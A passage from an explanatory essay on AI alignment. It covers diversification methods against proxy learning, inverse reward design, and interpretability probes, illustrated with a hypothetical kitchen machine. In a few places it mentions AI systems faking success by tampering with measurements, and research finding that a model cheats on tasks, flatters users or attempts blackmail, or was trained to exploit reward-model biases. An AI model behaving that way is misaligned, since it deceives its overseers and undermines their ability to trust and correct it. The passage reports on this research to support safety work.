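*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared Lee and colleagues' method with a similar one that makes the classifiers disagree as much as possible. Each method worked best at a particular mix rate, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when the second-best choice of network and pretraining was used instead of the best. So much of the outcome still depends on inductive bias, even in a method intended to get around it.

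Lee and colleagues had shown that 20 heads, each a different hypothesis, could cover all the straight lines that fit a two-dimensional toy problem. But Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two heads on real images, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch an unforeseen proxy by adding more.

Aligned AI and outside researchers later published their own method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). It increases the heads' disagreement only on the images where they already disagree most, and the designers set a minimum share of images on which the concepts must differ. With this minimum at 10%, the method beat its rivals at a mix rate of 10%, averaged over six sets of images and text that did not include HappyFaces. With the minimum at 50%, it did poorly whenever the true mix rate was lower.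 Designers who have never seen the conflicting cases can only estimate the rate, though the researchers found that the method's error on held-back data gives a useful hint.

They also tested their method on a problem closer to the kitchen machine's, telling real successes from ones an AI has faked by tampering with the measurements. It came close to the best existing method on one of two sets of tasks and did worse on the other. Their method doesn't use any of the measurements that might have been faked, so it might still work against an AI that leaves no signs of tampering in them. The best existing method would fail against such an AI because it relies on finding those signs.

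Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may end up differing only in something irrelevant. For example, two heads for "happy" might respond differently to the colour of the wallpaper while both still depend on the word.

All three methods need unlabelled examples in which one concept appears without the other. Nobody has to identify these examples, so the methods can catch an unsuspected proxy, but the collected pictures must include them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do without a separate set of unusual examples, but in 2008 there was no photograph of a molecular smiley face for any dataset to include.

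These experiments also train classifiers rather than agents. A better classifier could replace the kitchen machine's face-reading software and send the +1 more accurately. But the machine would still have to learn what to value from that +1, and could come to value visiting cars.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that a robot should take this into account and treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by what she really wants:

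P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β (beta) measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward.

Suppose a designer writes a reward of +1 for reaching a target and −0.2 for each square of grass. In training, the robot can reach the target over bare earth or over two squares of grass, so it takes the earth route. If her true value for grass is −0.2 a square, the earth route is worth 1 to her and the grass route 0.6. If it is +0.2, the earth route is still worth 1 but the grass route is worth 1.4. With β at 5 and a choice between writing −0.2 and +0.2, she would write −0.2 with a probability of 88% in the first case and 12% in the second, so the written number is good evidence that she dislikes grass.

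Her reward gives lava zero points because there was none in training. Any other number would have led to the same behaviour there, so the zero is no evidence of what lava is worth to her. Suppose the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −2, 0 or +2, and it has to choose between a short route over one square of lava and a detour over two squares of grass.

| True value of lava | Score of the lava route | Score of the grass route |
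|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| +2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 1 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | −1 | 0.6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava, because crossing earns a reward of 1 and avoiding it earns 0.6. A robot that is uncertain about the true reward also crosses if it chooses the plan with the highest average reward. Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot also plans cautiously, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the plan with the best worst case.

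In their grid world, there was no lava in training, but 5% of the test squares were lava. Robots that reasoned in this way stepped into it less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. Both kinds did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that knew only earth, grass and targets. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake some of the lava for a target. The cautious robots had to infer the designer's wishes from routes planned over ground the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to find a reward that fitted those routes and to judge how uncertain to be about it.

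Another version of the experiment is closer to the problem of smiles and well-being. Two sensors agree about every kind of ground in training, but one reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. The cautious robot goes where both sensors indicate a target. A kitchen machine that couldn't tell whether its designers meant smiles or well-being would likewise look for plans that are good for both, so it would reject a plan that produced only smiles, such as taking a photograph during a quarrel.

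This remedy most directly addresses cases nobody thought of, because it makes the robot cautious about everything its training never tested. But the robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids the lava. A robot that met something new every day might hardly act at all. They expect that the robot will have to ask its designer questions.

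The rewards the robot considers must also include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only rewards that add up weighted features, and a robot that described the ground by its colour might have no way to represent what is wrong with lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this restriction and requires only a prior over possible rewards and a practical way to update it. To write such a prior for human welfare, designers would still have to answer many of the questions whose answers they had hoped to teach by example.

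Inverse reward design and minimax regret address different mistakes. Minimax regret finds machines that learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. Inverse reward design allows for an incorrect reward but assumes the machine acts on the conclusions it draws. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future training methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in the rare situations their search finds, which would combine the two approaches.

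### Looking inside the network

A person who can see what a network relies on may be able to tell which concept it learned without a case in which the concepts separate. Lee and colleagues took one training picture, which showed a digit next to a vehicle, and both heads gave it the same label. They mapped the parts of the picture that mattered to each head and found that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew the purpose of the task could have chosen the right head from that picture alone. For the kitchen machine, this would mean finding out on an ordinary morning, when everyone was both well and smiling, which of the two it had learned to value.

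The usual tool for larger networks is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's internal activity. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that these probes often score well while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept. The study trained a second set of probes to detect only the accompanying features and compared the two sets. The original labels have the same problem. If smiles and well-being go together in 98 of 100 test scenes, a probe that detects the network's representation of smiles will be right about well-being 98% of the time. Byrnes's plan to find the neurons for "human flourishing" and raise their valence depends on avoiding this mistake.

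Changing a representation and seeing whether the behaviour changes is a much better test than measuring a probe's accuracy, because it can show that the model uses the representation. Researchers at Anthropic report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude has internal representations of emotion concepts, and that these affect its preferences and how often it flatters users, cheats on tasks or attempts blackmail. This doesn't show that the model values those emotions. A person in a panic cheats more readily than a calm one without having panic as a goal. The maze network's cheese channels raised a similar doubt.

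Inspecting a model has sometimes revealed a hidden objective, as in the blind audits of a model trained to exploit reward models' biases, but those auditors knew there was something to find.

Inspection handles unforeseen situations better than unforeseen concepts. It doesn't require anyone to imagine the funeral or the molecular smiley face, but a probe can only look for a concept that somebody has named, and nobody is likely to build one for the grandmother's car. A method that explains an image classifier's mistakes using a list of named concepts partly helps. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports that when the concept responsible was missing from the list, the method picked out similar concepts or ones that often occur with it. A list without the car might still point to "driveway" and "visitor", and a designer could then check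 what happens when the grandmother arrives.
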